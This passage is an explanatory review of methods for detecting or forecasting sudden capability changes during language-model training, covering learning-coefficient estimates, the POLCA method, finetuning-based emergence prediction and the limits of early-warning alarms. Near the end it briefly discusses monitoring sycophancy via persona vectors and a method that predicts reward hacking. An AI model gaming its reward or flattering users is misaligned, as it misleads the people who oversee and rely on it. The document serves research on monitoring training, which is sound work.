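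Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the usual estimate. Starting from a checkpoint, researchers make small, noisy training steps that stay close to the original weights, and record how much higher the loss is on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss restricts the random steps. Researchers can repeat this calculation at many checkpoints to get a curve without naming an ability or identifying a circuit.

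*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) compared such curves with changes in structure and behaviour in two training settings. As *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) recounts, this work divided a language model's training into five stages:

| Stage | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1 | predicts common pairs of tokens |
| 2 | predicts longer patterns, which may have gaps |
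| 3 | previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | induction heads begin to form |
| 5 | not determined |

The method let researchers identify the fifth stage without knowing what to look for, but they could not tell what the model was learning during it, which is the method's main weakness. If developers found a stage like this while training a frontier model, they would not know whether the change was dangerous.

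Barez and colleagues say that evidence for the coefficient is largely retrospective, since researchers match changes in the curve to known events after training. No one has yet shown that it can predict a transition in advance. The original study also says that its evidence linking the loss landscape to development is preliminary.

The coefficient also changes during grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that its course tracks the onset of generalisation and correlates with how severe the grokking is under different training settings. In the theory, if solutions a and b fit n training examples about equally well, the preference between them depends mainly on

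(λ_a − λ_b) · ln n

so a larger dataset strengthens the preference for the solution with the lower coefficient. This resembles the circuit-efficiency account, with a different measure of simplicity. But the theory describes Bayesian learning, and tracking the onset of generalisation is not the same as predicting it.

Researchers can get more detail by estimating the coefficient for one attention head at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, George Wang and colleagues did this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The curves for heads with different functions grew increasingly different, and the researchers also found a previously undocumented circuit for common sequences of tokens. The induction score, by contrast, can only find heads that do induction. Estimating the coefficient for each head takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

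*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) argues that in larger models, these measurements could reveal when and where a mechanism forms, but not which computation has changed. The measurements are difficult to check because a pretrained language model does not come with an independently identified mechanism to compare them against.

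### Searching for breakthroughs without naming them

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sudden changes that the average loss conceals. Its premise is that one example can depend on several skills. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, a change in one direction of weight space lowers an example's loss by 0.3, while a change in another direction raises it by 0.2. The total falls by only 0.1, which conceals the size of both changes.

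Their method, POLCA, separates these effects in three steps:

1. At checkpoints throughout the run, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Discard directions along which the average loss rises over the whole run.
2. For each example, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved. A smaller correction accounts for curvature.
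3. For each direction, group the examples whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

They first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 47 + 25, the tens digit depends on a 1 carried from the units. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by position, and failed to isolate the ones that required carrying. POLCA isolated them much better:

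| Basis for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

"Late" means after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it produces a separate set of groups for each direction and the table shows the best group across all directions. But each group contained at least 150 digits, so a share of 97 per cent is unlikely to be luck.

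The late breakthroughs are less convincing. The team's formula finds the point where a curve's slope changes most. Every curve has such a point, even one with only small fluctuations, so some of the 36 per cent may not be breakthroughs. The curves the team plots for carrying do show clear changes, but counting real breakthroughs would also require a minimum jump size.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that fit a simple grammatical label. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. This supports the idea that a smooth average can hide many small jumps, although the labels cover only grammar and the team refined them by hand.

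POLCA can therefore find skills that nobody specified beforehand, but the published version finds them after training. It uses checkpoints from the whole run to choose directions, and the final loss to decide which to keep. Random directions are available from the start, but they revealed few late breakthroughs. A version that used only past checkpoints could run during training, but it might miss a skill whose direction had not yet become important. Running it on larger models would be harder, because finding the directions takes a lot of compute and the method needs frequent checkpoints.

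### Predicting when a known task becomes possible

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to use models that do no better than chance on a task to predict when stronger models will succeed at it, though they chose the tasks in advance. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task lets it succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining.

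They describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, then rising in a straight line:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, so weaker models can succeed. If D is the number of examples, the threshold follows

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, fit the constants, and extrapolate the curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. With invented values of 0.05 for k, 1 for α and 1.72 for C, the threshold is 2.18 with 10,000 examples, 2.07 with 1,000 and 1.80 with five. A model with a pretraining loss of 1.95 would fail when prompted with five examples, but its success after fine-tuning would help locate the threshold.

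Snell and colleagues fitted the curve using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model series, at 3 billion parameters. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. By leaving out the more advanced checkpoints, they measured how much further training computation the predictions could cover:

| Benchmark | Extra training computation covered |
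|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

This is the strongest forecasting result here, because the larger models played no part in fitting the curve. But the larger models already existed, and the team compared different forms of the curve on the same four benchmarks, so the accuracy may be lower on a new task. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though another made with less training computation succeeded.

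An error of 0.1 in loss can also be important, because for large models a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in model size. In a separate test, Snell and colleagues used Llama 2 to predict performance on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark that even the 70-billion-parameter model almost completely failed. They put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they translated into a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because there was no larger Llama 2 model.

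The method needs a training set for the task, so it cannot forecast an ability nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model or just reveal an ability already there. They expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

Other forecasts have the same limitation. Barez and colleagues describe *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's personality, so developers can monitor a trait during training if they have already named it. Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 method that predicts reward hacking from signals such as the variety of a model's outputs. It scored 0.82, meaning it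 would rank a case that led to reward hacking above one that didn't about 82 per cent of the time.

### Obstacles to a reliable alarm

Even a fairly accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory checks 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, and a dangerous ability begins to develop in five of them. A detector that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would raise about 54 alarms, about 50 of them false. If models acquire many harmless skills abruptly, a method that responds to every internal change could do much worse. Developers would need a second test to identify what caused each alarm, and it would have to work before the ability appeared in the model's behaviour.

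Chance differences between runs also make forecasting harder. Barak and colleagues found that timing depended on the initial weights, and some Pythia abilities appeared at very different training steps with different random seeds. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their results cannot show how much the timing would vary. This variation is a bigger problem for predicting the timing before training than for measuring a signal during the run, but a signal that gave 5,000 steps of warning in one run might still give none in the next.

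Researchers have also tested most signals on abilities they had already chosen. Kangaslahti and colleagues could score POLCA on carrying because they knew which sums required it, and the routing measures in OLMoE tracked accuracy on benchmarks picked in advance. Such tests can show that a method can detect a known skill, but they provide little evidence about how many unknown skills it misses.

Public evidence from frontier models is scarce. The local learning coefficient and POLCA results described above come mostly from small models, and Snell and colleagues could verify their predictions only for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Laboratories can try these methods on their own checkpoints, but outsiders can assess the results only if the laboratories publish them.

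Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning signals need to predict outcomes before anyone observes them. Researchers could test a signal by fixing it and its alarm threshold before a training run starts, then recording every alarm as it happens. A separate team could test the checkpoints on a wide range of tasks without seeing the alarms. Comparing the two records would show how often an alarm came before a new ability, how much warning it gave, and how many abilities appeared without an alarm.
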